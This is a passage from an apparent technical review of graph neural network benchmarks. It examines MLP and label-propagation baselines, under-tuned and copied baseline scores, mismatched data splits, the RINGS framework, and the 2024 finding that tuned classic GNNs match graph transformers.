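| Coauthor CS | 88.3 | 76.7 | 91.1 | 2.8 |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9 | 86.8 | 92.8 | 3.9 |

Predictions from edges alone are more accurate than predictions from features alone on five of the seven graphs, so comparing a GNN only with an MLP can make the GNN look better than it is. A new model that scored 74% on Cora would beat the MLP by almost 16 points but do no better than a method that ignores the node features.

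Edges can be informative even when an MLP ties with a GNN. On Coauthor Physics, label propagation reaches 86.8% without any features. An MLP that matched the GCN there would show that the keywords and the edges largely carry the same information about an author's field. The edges could still help someone who lacked the keywords. But the graph would be a poor benchmark for GNNs, because a model that used the edges well would score about the same as one that ignored them.

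The number of labels matters because an MLP has to learn from labelled examples which words go with which class. A GNN has to learn this too, but it also learns from the words of each labelled node's neighbours. Extra labels should therefore help the MLP more, and a dataset that needs its graph with 60 labels may not need it with 10,000.

### The tuned MLP

Katsman and colleagues tuned the MLP with a Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. They averaged accuracy over five runs. Tuning every GNN as well would have exceeded their computing budget, so they took the GNN scores from earlier papers, along with the scores of the older, untuned MLP.

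| Dataset | MLP, earlier papers | MLP, tuned | GCN, earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 44.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Amazon Photo | 69.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Coauthor CS | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| PubMed | 74.2 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Cora | 61.6 | 69.4 | 81.3 |

On CiteSeer, tuning the MLP also improved on the earlier 61.0%, but the GNNs kept a substantial lead. Katsman and colleagues concluded that the graph adds little on the five datasets in the table other than CiteSeer and Cora. Part of their case is that the tuned MLP beats at least one published GNN on each of the five, and all but one on Coauthor Physics.

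Beating one GNN is a low bar, and on Amazon Photo it means almost nothing. The tuned MLP scores 88.0% there, and the only GNN in the comparison that scores lower is the GAT, with 85.7%. The GAT's score is an average from the 2018 study that was lowered by failed runs, and a typical run of any of these GNNs would have beaten the MLP.

### Where the 44.9% came from

Katsman and colleagues credit the older MLP scores to a 2020 paper by Meng Liu and others on deeper GNNs. But for the Amazon and Coauthor graphs, the means and standard deviations are identical to those that Shchur and colleagues published in 2018, so the 44.9% must come from that earlier paper. Katsman and colleagues describe the MLP as under-tuned in multiple papers, but the matching numbers suggest that, on these four graphs, later papers copied the results of a single under-tuned experiment.

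Shchur and colleagues chose the MLP's settings on Cora and CiteSeer and reused them on every other dataset. The MLP had 64 hidden units, a dropout rate of 0.8 and a weight penalty of 0.01. The dropout rate was the highest in their search grid, and the penalty was ten times the GCN's. This strong regularisation may suit Cora and CiteSeer, which have thousands of word features and very few labels, but Amazon Computers has only 767 features.

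The logistic regression results in the same paper show that the MLP's configuration was at fault. Logistic regression scored 64.1% on Amazon Computers with the same features and the same number of labels. A network with a hidden layer can represent almost anything that a linear classifier can, so an MLP that trails by 19 points has been trained badly. Logistic regression also beat the MLP on Amazon Photo, by 73.0% to 69.6%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of dropout and the weight penalty, but the GCN did well with the same dropout rate, so the penalty is the more likely cause.

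The logistic regression result also limits how much the edges could have contributed. The GCN beat the MLP by 37.7 points on Amazon Computers but logistic regression by only 18.5, so about half of its apparent advantage over feature-only methods came from the MLP's settings. Better tuning at 20 labels per class might have reduced the rest, but we can't tell how much from the 82.6% that Katsman and colleagues obtained, because their MLP probably had more labels.

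### Which split did the tuned MLP use?

Katsman and colleagues do not say which data split they used. The GCN scores they copied come from the low-label protocol, so the comparison is fair only if the tuned MLP was also trained on about 20 labels per class.

The MLP's PubMed score of 86.8% makes that very hard to believe. It is 8.0 points above the copied GCN score and 6.3 points above the 80.5% scored by DAGNN, the GNN from the 2020 paper. With 60 labels, a model that sees only the words is unlikely to do so much better than GNNs that see the same words and the citations. The score looks ordinary next to results from training with many more labels. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, the GCN reached 88.0% on PubMed with 18,217 training labels.

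A second clue comes from a later experiment in the paper's appendix, in which Katsman and colleagues tuned their own GCN on PubMed. They write that the gap between it and the MLP "closes entirely" once the models have all 500 features, so their GCN must also have scored about 87%. Several groups had already tuned the GCN under the low-label protocol and got 77% to 79%, so better tuning is unlikely to explain another eight points.

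The most plausible explanation is that both of their models trained on many more labels than the GNNs in the table. The table of citation results also lists a GNN called ACM-Snowball-3 at 91.4% on PubMed, far above any other known score under the low-label protocol, so readers comparing scores in that column are probably comparing results from two different tasks.

On Amazon Computers, the mismatch produces a false tie between the tuned MLP and the copied GCN, which both score 82.6%. The GCN that Katsman and colleagues tuned themselves scored above 85% with only 100 of the 767 features.

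### Tuning both models together

The reduced-feature experiment is better evidence because the same researchers tuned both models on the same data. They made several versions of each dataset, keeping all of its edges but only some of its feature columns. Amazon Computers, for example, had versions with 100 to 700 columns, in steps of 100. The researchers tuned an MLP and a GCN on each version and averaged five runs.

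| Dataset | Gap between GCN and MLP as features are added |
|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | shrinks from over 30 points to under 6 |
| Amazon Photo | shrinks considerably |
| CiteSeer | shrinks considerably |
| PubMed | closes entirely at 500 features |
| Coauthor Physics | closes at 7,000 features |
| Coauthor CS | MLP ahead from 5,000 features |
| Cora | stays at 15 to 20 points beyond 600 features |

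A GCN with all the features has no visible advantage on PubMed or the two Coauthor graphs. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) also found plain MLPs hard to beat on these three datasets in published results.

Amazon Computers belongs in a different group, because a model that ignored its edges would do noticeably worse than a GCN. The MLP misclassifies 17.4% of the test products, so a GCN lead of just under six points would mean about a third fewer errors. That lead is also several times larger than the differences between leading GNNs. Katsman and colleagues treat it as small, and it is small compared with the original 37.7 points.

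The case for CiteSeer is less clear. In the main text, Katsman and colleagues name it with Cora as a potentially reasonable benchmark because the tuned MLP scored well below the published GNNs. In the appendix, they find that the gap between the MLP and the GNN on CiteSeer narrows considerably when they tune both models, and their final recommendations include Cora but not CiteSeer.

The experiment has the same weakness as the first one, an unknown split. If the models had many labels, the results apply only to the high-label protocol and don't contradict the 2018 finding that the GCN beats both feature-only methods on PubMed by almost eight points when it has 60 labels.

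### Do the features contain the graph?

Katsman and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap to features that "leak" information about the graph. This would differ from the leakage of test information discussed earlier, since an MLP may fairly use all the features. Their claim is also stronger than the experiment supports, because the gap can close even when the features contain no information about the edges beyond what the class implies.

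Suppose there are two equally common classes and $m$ independent features. Each feature has a mean of +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible accuracy using only a node's own features is $\Phi(0.05\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each node has eight neighbours, all of its own class, averaging its features with theirs divides the standard deviation by three, so accuracy rises to $\Phi(0.15\sqrt{m})$.

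| Features | Own features only | Averaged with neighbours | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.1 | 93.3 | 24 |
| 400 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 16 |
| 900 | 93.3 | over 99.9 | 7 |
| 1,600 | 97.7 | over 99.9 | 2 |

The result resembles the curves for Amazon Computers. The graph-based method starts high and has little room to improve, while the feature-only method catches up. It does so even though the features in this example depend only on the class, so they contain no information about which members of a class are linked. The simplest explanation for the real graphs is also that a long list of words identifies most products or authors well enough without their neighbours.

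A direct test would be to predict the edges from the features. Katsman and colleagues did this on an artificial graph of 1,000 nodes. They first gave the nodes random features and asked each model to tell linked pairs from unlinked ones. The measure was the chance that a random linked pair gets a higher score than a random unlinked pair, so guessing gives 50%. The MLP scored 49.1% and the GCN 54.7%. They then generated each node's features partly from those of a neighbour:

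$$x_{\text{child}} = \gamma\, x_{\text{parent}} + z$$

Here $z$ is fresh noise and $\gamma$ sets how much a node inherits. With $\gamma$ at 0.6 or above, the MLP reached about 60%. These features contain information about the edges, and the MLP could use it.

They did not report such a test on the seven standard graphs. They did run one on three social networks, where the tuned MLP scored 50% to 60% and the GCN 83% to 91%, and they recommend these networks as benchmarks. However, those results are for link prediction, which can require the graph even when node labels are easy to predict from the features.

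### RINGS: removing one source of information at a time

Comparing an MLP with a GCN is a special case of a more general test. In the GCN formula from the first section, a node without neighbours has $d_i = 1$, so the layer reduces to $\sigma(h_i W)$, an ordinary MLP layer. A GCN on a graph with all its edges removed is therefore an MLP.

In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) built the RINGS framework around changes of this kind. They call the edges and the features the two "modes" of a dataset and alter one without changing the other. They can delete all edges, link every pair of nodes, or draw the edges at random. They can also replace the features with random numbers, or give every node a unique marker that carries no content ("complete features").

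Their first measure, performance separability, tests whether models do detectably better on the original data than on the altered versions. In the Enzymes dataset, for example, each of the 600 proteins is a small graph, and the task is to classify it as one of six types of enzyme. For each version of the data, Coupette and colleagues tuned a GCN, a GAT and a GIN (a GNN that sums the neighbours' features and passes the result through a small MLP). They then trained each tuned model 100 times and used the one with the best average.

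| Version of Enzymes | Best mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 57.2 |
| No edges | 61.5 |
| All pairs linked | 56.6 |
| Random edges | 44.8 |
| Unique markers as features | 41.4 |
| Random features | 18.2 |

To compare two versions, they computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of 100 scores. They then shuffled the scores between the versions 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. They required significance at the 1% level after correcting for the number of comparisons.

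On Enzymes, the GNNs did significantly better without the edges. The lead is smaller by AUROC, at 84.0% against 82.8%, and it is no longer significant with a different test statistic or a stricter threshold. At the very least, the edges don't help these GNNs. The features clearly matter, since replacing them with random ones lowers accuracy almost to the one in six expected from guessing.

Such a result needs careful interpretation. The version with unique markers contains no descriptions of the nodes, yet the models still classify 41.4% of the proteins correctly. The graphs therefore contain some information about the class, perhaps only through their size, but the models can't add it to what they learn from the real features.

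The second measure, mode complementarity, uses no model and no labels. It compares how far apart the nodes are in the graph with how far apart they are in their features. After dividing each set of distances by its maximum, one averages the absolute differences over all pairs of nodes:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \left|D_S(i,j) - D_F(i,j)\right|$$

$D_S$ is the distance in the graph and $D_F$ the distance between the features. If the measure is near 0, the two modes are redundant. In their experiments, Coupette and colleagues used a diffusion distance for the graph, which treats two nodes as close if information spreading from each of them reaches the same places. They also allow a simpler distance, the number of links between two nodes. With it, we can compute the measure by hand for the four-paper chain A–B–C–D, whose features were (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1).

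| Pair | Graph distance | Feature distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| A, C | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| A, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, C | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| B, D | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| C, D | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The average complementarity is 0.24, so papers that are close in the chain also tend to have similar words. Complementarity would be the same if the papers had completely different topics, so it can't show whether a particular task needs the graph. A high value doesn't prove quality either, because features made of noise produce one too. Coupette and colleagues therefore also check whether the distances within each mode vary enough to be interesting.

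Coupette and colleagues applied RINGS to 13 datasets for classifying whole graphs and used the results to recommend which ones to keep. Only three showed the pattern expected when both the graph structure and the node features matter. None of the 13 is a citation or co-purchase dataset, and the paper leaves node classification to future work.

The feature experiment by Katsman and colleagues covers one part of a RINGS analysis of the seven graphs, the version without edges. A version with random edges would be a useful addition. If a GCN did as well on PubMed with random edges as with the real ones, it would have learned to ignore its neighbours. If it did much worse, the real citations would at least be harmless, which cannot be concluded from a tie with the MLP. Researchers would also have to report the size of each difference, because with 100 runs per version even half a point can be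 statistically significant.

### Using the graph without a deep network

On Cora, where the edges clearly matter, it is still an open question how much of a GNN one needs to use them. In 2019 Felix Wu and others proposed SGC, short for simple graph convolution, which removes the nonlinear function between the GCN's layers. The weight matrices then merge into one:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^K X W)$$

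With $K = 2$, each node's features blend with those of nodes up to two links away, as in the standard GCN. This blending has no learned weights, so a program can do it once before training. The only part left to train is a logistic regression on the blended features.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.3 | 71.1 | 78.8 |
| SGC | 81.7 | 71.3 | 78.9 |

Katsman and colleagues collected these published scores for their comparison. SGC matches the GCN on all three graphs. The older MLP in the same comparison scored 61.6% on Cora, so averaging over neighbours accounts for nearly all of the graph's 20-point benefit, and the hidden layer brings no detectable improvement in these scores.

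Correct and Smooth, which Qian Huang, Horace He and others introduced in 2020, starts with a simple model that ignores the edges, such as an MLP, then uses the graph to adjust the predictions in two steps. The first step spreads the model's errors on the labelled nodes along the edges, on the assumption that linked nodes have similar errors. The second resets the labelled nodes to their true classes and averages predictions between neighbours.

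In the four-paper chain, A is known to be about neural networks and D about genetics. Suppose an MLP puts the probability of genetics at 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.9 for D. It is 0.2 too high on A and 0.1 too low on D. In one version of the method, the corrections for A and D stay fixed while they spread, exactly like the labels in label propagation. B then receives two thirds of A's correction and one third of D's:

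$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-0.2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(+0.1) = -0.1$$

This lowers B to 0.4, so it now leans towards neural networks. The two corrections to C cancel out. The smoothing step then pulls B and C towards their neighbours, with A at 0 and D at 1.

Katsman and colleagues report that the 2020 method matched most leading models, which had at least ten times as many parameters. Methods like this show that a dataset can need its edges without needing a network that learns how to use them. An MLP baseline cannot show whether a dataset needs such a network or only the edges. *Do Graph Neural Networks Improve Node Representation Learning for All* raises a similar doubt about whether a GNN is needed. It argues that GNNs have drawbacks that simpler methods of learning a vector for each node from the graph do not, and that the common benchmarks often hide these drawbacks.

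From 2021, some researchers trained an MLP to imitate a GNN's predictions, so that the finished model needs no edges. This MLP can learn from the GNN's predictions on thousands of unlabelled nodes. If it then does as well as the GNN, the features were sufficient and the ordinary MLP had only lacked labels. GraphAny, the foundation model described earlier, contains linear models that work much like SGC. In Copetti and colleagues' tests on Coauthor CS, fixed propagation nearly tied with pretrained GNNs, which suggests that it remains a serious competitor.

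These simple methods do well on the standard graphs partly because linked nodes there usually share a class. They did worse than a GCN on Penn94, a network of students' Facebook friendships with little homophily. Ritzert reproduces results from a 2021 paper by Derek Lim and others in which the GCN scored 82.5%, the better version of Correct and Smooth scored 78.4%, and an MLP scored 73.6%. SGC scored 66.8% with one propagation step and 76.1% with two.

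## Are new models compared with properly tuned older ones?

New models are often compared with older ones that were not properly tuned. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) tuned three GNNs from 2016 and 2017 over the same range of settings as graph transformers, a newer family of models. The transformers' published lead on the citation, Amazon and Coauthor graphs disappeared. Ritzert (2026) compared results from 885 papers and found that 67.1% of the papers analysed reported a significantly lower score for at least one method than an earlier paper had. Some of those gaps may come from chance or from different data splits.

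### Two equal models with different search budgets

A model's best result tends to improve as researchers try more combinations of settings. They have much more reason to search widely for their own model than for an older one.

Suppose models X and Y are equally good. For each of them, one in ten settings gives 84% accuracy, three in ten give 82% and the other six give 80%. The expected best accuracy after trying $n$ random settings follows from a formula that Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed for reporting results:

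$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\left(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right)$$

$P(V \le v)$ is the share of settings that score $v$ or less. In this example the sum simplifies to $84 - 2(0.9^n) - 2(0.6^n)$.

| Settings tried | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 |
| 3 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 84.0 |

If a researcher tries 50 settings for a new model X and only one for an older model Y, X will score three points higher on average and win about nine times in ten. X's score is valid and reproducible, but it would be a mistake to credit the lead to X's design, since it comes from the extra tuning. Running more seeds would not reveal this error, because Y would keep its poor setting in every run and the lead would only look more significant.

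Equal budgets fix the problem in this example because the two models respond to tuning in the same way. Real models differ. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a convolutional network on a task of classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network was better with more. They therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of expected validation accuracy against budget. (Estimating that curve from a limited number of trials has its own difficulties. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the original estimator is biased and tends to come out too low. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, later found that biased estimators nevertheless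 led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was best.)

Too little training time can also make a good setting look bad. With a low learning rate the weights change slowly, so a model may need more passes over the data than a short limit or a strict early stopping rule allows. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from recommending machine learning models to users. Raising the limit from 100 passes to 500 increased one method's score from 0.1204 to 0.1379, which closed about two thirds of its gap to a rival at 0.1475. The order of the strongest methods did not change.

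### Training techniques that the older models lacked

Newer models often come with training techniques that the original GCN did not use, or used differently. Luo and colleagues write a GCN layer with all of them as

$$h_i' = \mathrm{Dropout}\left(\sigma\left(\mathrm{Norm}\left(h_i W_r + \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j W\right)\right)\right)$$

The sum is the ordinary GCN layer from the first section. Norm is normalisation, which makes training more stable and allows higher learning rates. The term $h_i W_r$ is a residual connection, which passes the node's own representation to the next layer without mixing it with its neighbours' representations. This helps a deep network keep nodes distinguishable. Dropout was already part of the 2016 GCN, but its best rate varies from graph to graph.

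Techniques such as normalisation and residual connections are not specific to one architecture. If a new model uses them and the GCN it is compared with does not, the difference in their scores reflects both the new design and the techniques.

### Copied scores

Researchers copy many of the baseline scores in their results tables from earlier papers instead of retuning the baselines. *Exploring the Global-to-Local Attention Scheme in Graph Transformers* (2025), for example, uses the scores from each baseline's original paper whenever the split, features and other data settings match. This keeps the data comparable, but a GCN score from years ago still reflects how models were tuned at the time.

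Copying saves a lot of computation. In *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026) gave each baseline 100 tuning trials. On one graph, tuning a GCN took just over a day, while a single training run with the chosen settings took eight minutes.

Podstawski found apparent copying in work that combines graphs with language models. In one part of the results table for a method called KCoT, all 32 baseline scores are identical to those in the paper on an earlier method, LLaGA. The KCoT paper adopts LLaGA's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that the scores came from the LLaGA paper.

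When a paper copies a baseline score from earlier work, the choice of source can affect the comparison more than the new method does. On LLaGA's split of PubMed, one paper reports 94.2% for a method called GraphGPT and another reports 81.8%. The two papers may have used different node features, so both scores may be correct. But a new method at 90% would beat GraphGPT by about eight points or lose to it by about four, depending on the source. Podstawski also points to a paper that reports 48.4% for a GCN on Cora with 20 labels per class, where a GCN normally reaches about 81.5%. That paper replaced the usual word features with embeddings from a language model, and the rest of its protocol may also differ.

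### The 2024 reassessment

Graph transformers use attention to let a node draw on any other node, not just its neighbours. By 2024, papers had reported higher scores for several of these models than for the GCN, the GAT and GraphSAGE on the standard graphs. Luo and colleagues suspected that poor settings had lowered the older models' scores.

They took over the search space of Polynormer, one of the leading transformers:

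| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Width of each layer | 64, 256, 512 |
| Layers | 1 to 10 |
| Dropout rate | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Normalisation | none, batch, layer |
| Residual connections | with, without |

This grid has 2,160 combinations. Training could last up to 2,500 passes, and the final score came from the version of the model with the best validation accuracy. Luo and colleagues then retrained the transformers over the same settings and also tuned the settings specific to each transformer. This is more tuning than in the 2018 study by Shchur and colleagues, which treated models equally but chose one configuration per model and used it on every dataset.

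The citation networks had 20 training labels per class. The Amazon and Coauthor graphs used 60% of their nodes for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Each score is a mean over five runs with different starting weights. "Best transformer" means the highest-scoring of the seven transformers compared.

| Dataset | GCN, published | GCN, tuned | Best transformer, published | Best transformer, retrained |
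|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.60 | 85.10 | 84.50 | 84.82 |
| CiteSeer | 71.60 | 73.14 | 72.73 | 72.73 |
| PubMed | 78.80 | 81.12 | 80.30 | 80.60 |
| Amazon Computers | 89.65 | 93.99 | 93.68 | 93.78 |
| Amazon Photo | 92.70 | 96.10 | 96.46 | 96.57 |
| Coauthor CS | 92.92 | 96.17 | 95.75 | 95.92 |
| Coauthor Physics | 96.18 | 97.46 | 97.34 | 97.35 |

In the published scores, the best transformer leads the GCN by 1.1 to 4.0 points. After tuning, the GCN is ahead on every graph except Photo, where GraphSAGE, at 96.78%, narrowly beats the best transformer. Tuning raised the GCN's scores by 1.3 to 4.3 points but the best transformer's by at most 0.3. The gains would differ in this way if researchers had already tuned the transformers well and the GCN badly.

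The published GCN scores come from earlier papers, so tuning may not be the only reason for the improvement. The comparison between the tuned GCN and the retrained transformers is more reliable, though some of the transformers may not have been retrained. The "retrained" GraphGPS has exactly the same mean and standard deviation as the published one on CiteSeer and PubMed, which suggests that Luo and colleagues reused the published scores, including the 72.73 in the CiteSeer row.

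The paper's main result is that classic GNNs came first on 17 of 18 datasets. On the seven graphs above, though, classic GNNs and transformers are roughly level, with the best classic GNN ahead of the best transformer by 0.1 to 0.5 points. On Cora, the lead of 0.28 points is about three of the 1,000 test papers. The full set of 18 includes some clearer wins for classic GNNs and one loss, on a graph of words from a Wikipedia article about the Roman Empire, where Polynormer scored 92.7% and the tuned GCN 91.3%.

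### Which settings mattered?

Luo and colleagues removed one technique at a time from the tuned models. The table shows how many points the GCN lost. A dash means the best GCN on that graph did not use the technique.

| Dataset | Without normalisation | Without dropout | Without residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | – | 1.64 | – |
| CiteSeer | – | 1.74 | – |
| PubMed | – | 0.98 | – |
| Amazon Computers | 1.39 | 0.21 | – |
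| Amazon Photo | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.67 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.87 | 0.22 | 1.46 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

Dropout matters most on the citation networks, where labels are few and overfitting is easy. The best GCN there used neither normalisation nor residual connections, so its layers are the same kind as in 2016. Its improvement must come from ordinary choices such as width, depth, learning rate, dropout rate and training time, or from any differences in data or code between the two sets of results.

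On Photo, the best GCN has six layers, and removing its residual connections lowers its score by 1.7 points. This drop probably overstates their value, because a six-layer network depends on residual connections more than a two-layer one, and the paper does not describe choosing a new depth after removing them. Removing them lowers the GCN's score far more, by 16.4 points, on the Roman Empire graph, where linked words usually belong to different classes.

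Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily*, offer a theoretical reason why deep GCNs need help of this kind. They start from a bound on how distinguishable the nodes can remain after $k$ layers:

$$d(H^{(k)}) \le L\,\lambda^k\, d(X)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the representations are from a state in which nodes with the same number of links have identical representations. The factor $\lambda$ depends on the graph and is below 1, so $\lambda^k$ shrinks with every layer. Only a larger $L$ can offset this. $L$ depends on the learned weights and measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input, and a large $L$ tends to make a network generalise badly. Gu and colleagues avoid this trade-off by keeping the information from each distance separate, and they report better results than 30 baselines.

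### Later tests of the result

The tuned models soon became baselines themselves. *Are Graph Transformers Necessary?* (2025) tunes its classic GNNs over the same Polynormer search space, and *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) tests classic GNNs on predictions about whole graphs. *Graph Transductive Sharpening* (2026) adds a new training method to the tuned GNNs and tries 25 combinations of learning rate and dropout around the 2024 values. Most scores change by less than one standard deviation, so the original search probably came close to the best values of those two settings, at least with the new method.

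The best replication is in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz, 2026). Their GCN scored 84.4% on Cora, 72.7% on CiteSeer and 80.0% on PubMed. These scores are 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than those of Luo and colleagues but higher than the old published ones. The GCN's scores on the Amazon and Coauthor graphs are also higher than the old published ones.

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz then asked whether the tuned GNNs had themselves been compared with a well-tuned competitor. Their method averages the features of each node's neighbours, then averages those averages, and so on up to a chosen distance. It can also take sums, maxima or minima. It concatenates the results with the node's own features and trains an MLP on them, so the propagation has no learned parameters. SGC, described in the previous section, also uses fixed propagation, but it keeps only the last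 step and uses a linear classifier.

With settings from the 2024 grid, the MLP scored 94.0% on Amazon Computers and 96.5% on Photo, compared with 93.9% and 96.5% for the best of the three GNNs. According to the paper's abstract, the method rivals or beats GNNs on 12 of 14 datasets. That count is generous, since it must include CiteSeer, where the method scored 70.5% and the GCN 72.7%. In the more detailed count in the text, the method scored better on five datasets, within the error or one point on five, and worse on four.

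*OpenGT* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 GNNs and graph transformers using the same splits and tuning procedure. Many transformers did about as well as the GNNs on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, as in the 2024 study. On graphs where linked nodes usually differ in class, most transformers did significantly better than the plain GNNs. However, the versions of Squirrel and Chameleon used have 5,201 and 2,277 nodes, so they contain the duplicated articles described earlier, and three of the other graphs have only 183 to 251 nodes. These results are therefore weak evidence against the 2024 finding, which used the filtered versions and larger graphs.

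Some new models still outperform well-tuned baselines. Platonov and colleagues compared nine graph foundation models with four types of GNN, each in two strong versions, one following Luo and colleagues, on ten datasets from a newer collection of industrial graphs. The six foundation models of older kinds lost to the tuned GNNs on every dataset where they could run. The other three, which build on models pretrained on many synthetic datasets, usually won. The best, GraphPFN, came first on all ten datasets after fine-tuning. On one graph of products, it scored 78.7%, compared with 73.5% for the best GNN.

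Podstawski's results for methods that use language models are similarly mixed. He ran 50 trials of each of four methods that need little compute and compared them with the best published result on 24 combinations of dataset and split. Correct and Smooth, starting from predictions based on word counts, trailed the published result by a median of 2.3 points and came within three points or did better on 15 of the 24. However, the published result was significantly better on 12 of the 22 combinations he could test. A three-point gain over a method that needs little compute may be real, but it is much less impressive than the gains over badly tuned GNNs that papers on language-model methods can report.

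### How common are outdated baselines?

Ritzert built a public leaderboard that gathers published results automatically. By 15 October 2026 it had 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. One language model screens titles and abstracts for papers on graph learning. Another reads the papers' source files, identifies which table reports on which dataset, and extracts the scores. The leaderboard leaves out ablations and special settings such as few-shot learning.

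The models copy numbers very reliably. When Ritzert ran six of them on ten papers, only 30 of 16,298 pairwise comparisons showed a difference larger than rounding, excluding one chemistry dataset with unit problems. In a manual check of ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct (precision), but the program found only 63.9% of the results it should have (recall), mostly because it rejected too many as incompatible.

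Ritzert then looked for scores that were significantly lower than another paper's score for the same method on the same dataset.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with at least one result below a value already published | 67.1% |
| Individual results below a value already published | 16.8% |
| Individual results below a value published before or since | 24.8% |
| Outdated results at least halfway to the best method once corrected, all datasets | 38.5% |
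| The same, citation datasets only | 26.2% |

The last two rows show how serious the gaps are. Suppose a new paper lists the GCN at 81.6% on Cora, another paper has already reported 85.1%, and the best method of any kind scores 86.6%. Using the newer GCN score would remove 70% of the best method's lead (3.5 of 5.0 points). Updating the score removes at least half of the lead for about one in four outdated results on citation datasets, compared with three in four on a benchmark for long-range interactions in graphs. Old baselines are therefore less misleading on citation datasets than elsewhere, but a quarter is still a large share.

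The share of papers that report standard deviations for more than 30% of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% in 2022 and has stayed near that level. On a fixed split, as explained earlier, these standard deviations usually reflect only differences in the starting weights.

The leaderboard also supports the main conclusion of the 2024 study. Message-passing GNNs lead on 52.8% of the node-prediction datasets, and graph transformers lead on 30.0%.

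### How far to trust the leaderboard's figures

Chance alone would make many results look outdated. Ritzert tests each difference at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so about 2.5% of comparisons between equally good scores would look outdated. A paper with 20 such comparisons would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. False alarms are more likely for popular baselines, because each new score is compared with the best of many earlier ones. If ten papers had already reported a method with the same true accuracy and the same spread, about 14% of new scores would fall significantly below the highest of them by luck. So 67.1% is a poor estimate of how many papers treat a baseline unfairly. The 16.8% is harder to explain by chance, since many methods have only a few earlier scores, but it must include some false alarms.

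When neither paper reports a standard deviation, any difference counts as significant. But when the number of runs is unknown, Ritzert assumes four, which makes significance harder to reach if the true number is larger. The low recall also means some better scores are missing from the database.

The leaderboard also matches methods by name, so it treats "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method. The tuned GCN on Amazon Photo has six layers, normalisation and residual connections, so a later paper that reports an ordinary two-layer GCN appears outdated. That criticism is fair if the paper claims to beat the best that a GCN can do, but not if it uses the two-layer model as a control for one change in design.

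The most serious problem for the datasets in this report is that a ranking may mix results from different splits. Ritzert acknowledges this and uses safeguards such as outlier detection and rules against explicit mismatches, but those rules cannot detect a mismatch when a paper does not state its split. The 99.2% precision does not show that the rankings avoid this problem, because Ritzert calculated it after removing the rows known to be incompatible.

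On PubMed, the GCN in the comparison by Zou and colleagues scores 79.0% with 60 training labels and 88.0% with 18,217. If a leaderboard combined the two settings, every later paper that reported the correct low-label score would seem to use an outdated baseline, nine points too low. If the best method scored, say, 92%, replacing 79.0% with 88.0% would close more than two thirds of the gap, so the supposed error would count as severe.

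Mixing results obtained with different numbers of training labels could also make MLPs look too strong. For each dataset, Ritzert compares the best MLP score from any paper, regardless of year, with the best score for another method in each paper. On PubMed and the two Coauthor graphs, many papers have no method that beats this MLP. But methods that use only node features improve a lot with more labels. In Podstawski's tests, logistic regression on the text of PubMed papers scored 72.7% with 60 labels and 91.0% with 60% of the nodes for training. Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN scored 81.1% with 60 labels, which is about eight points higher than logistic regression with the same number of labels, but about ten points lower than logistic regression with the larger training set.

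On the Coauthor graphs, the tuned MLP of Katsman and colleagues beats GCNs trained on 20 labels per class but scores about three points below the GCNs that Luo and colleagues trained on 60% of the nodes. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz found that an MLP without neighbour features did worse than their other models. These results weaken the case that the edges do not help, but they do not prove that the edges help, because the split behind the scores of Katsman and colleagues is unknown.

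Ritzert finds fewer outdated baselines on Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) datasets and suggests that the manually maintained leaderboard makes good scores easy to look up. The datasets also have official splits, which leave less room for mixing protocols and could also explain the lower rate. OGB's submission rules call for a list of every setting researchers tuned and the values they tried. This would help readers spot when some models were tuned more than others, but the leaderboard doesn't display it.

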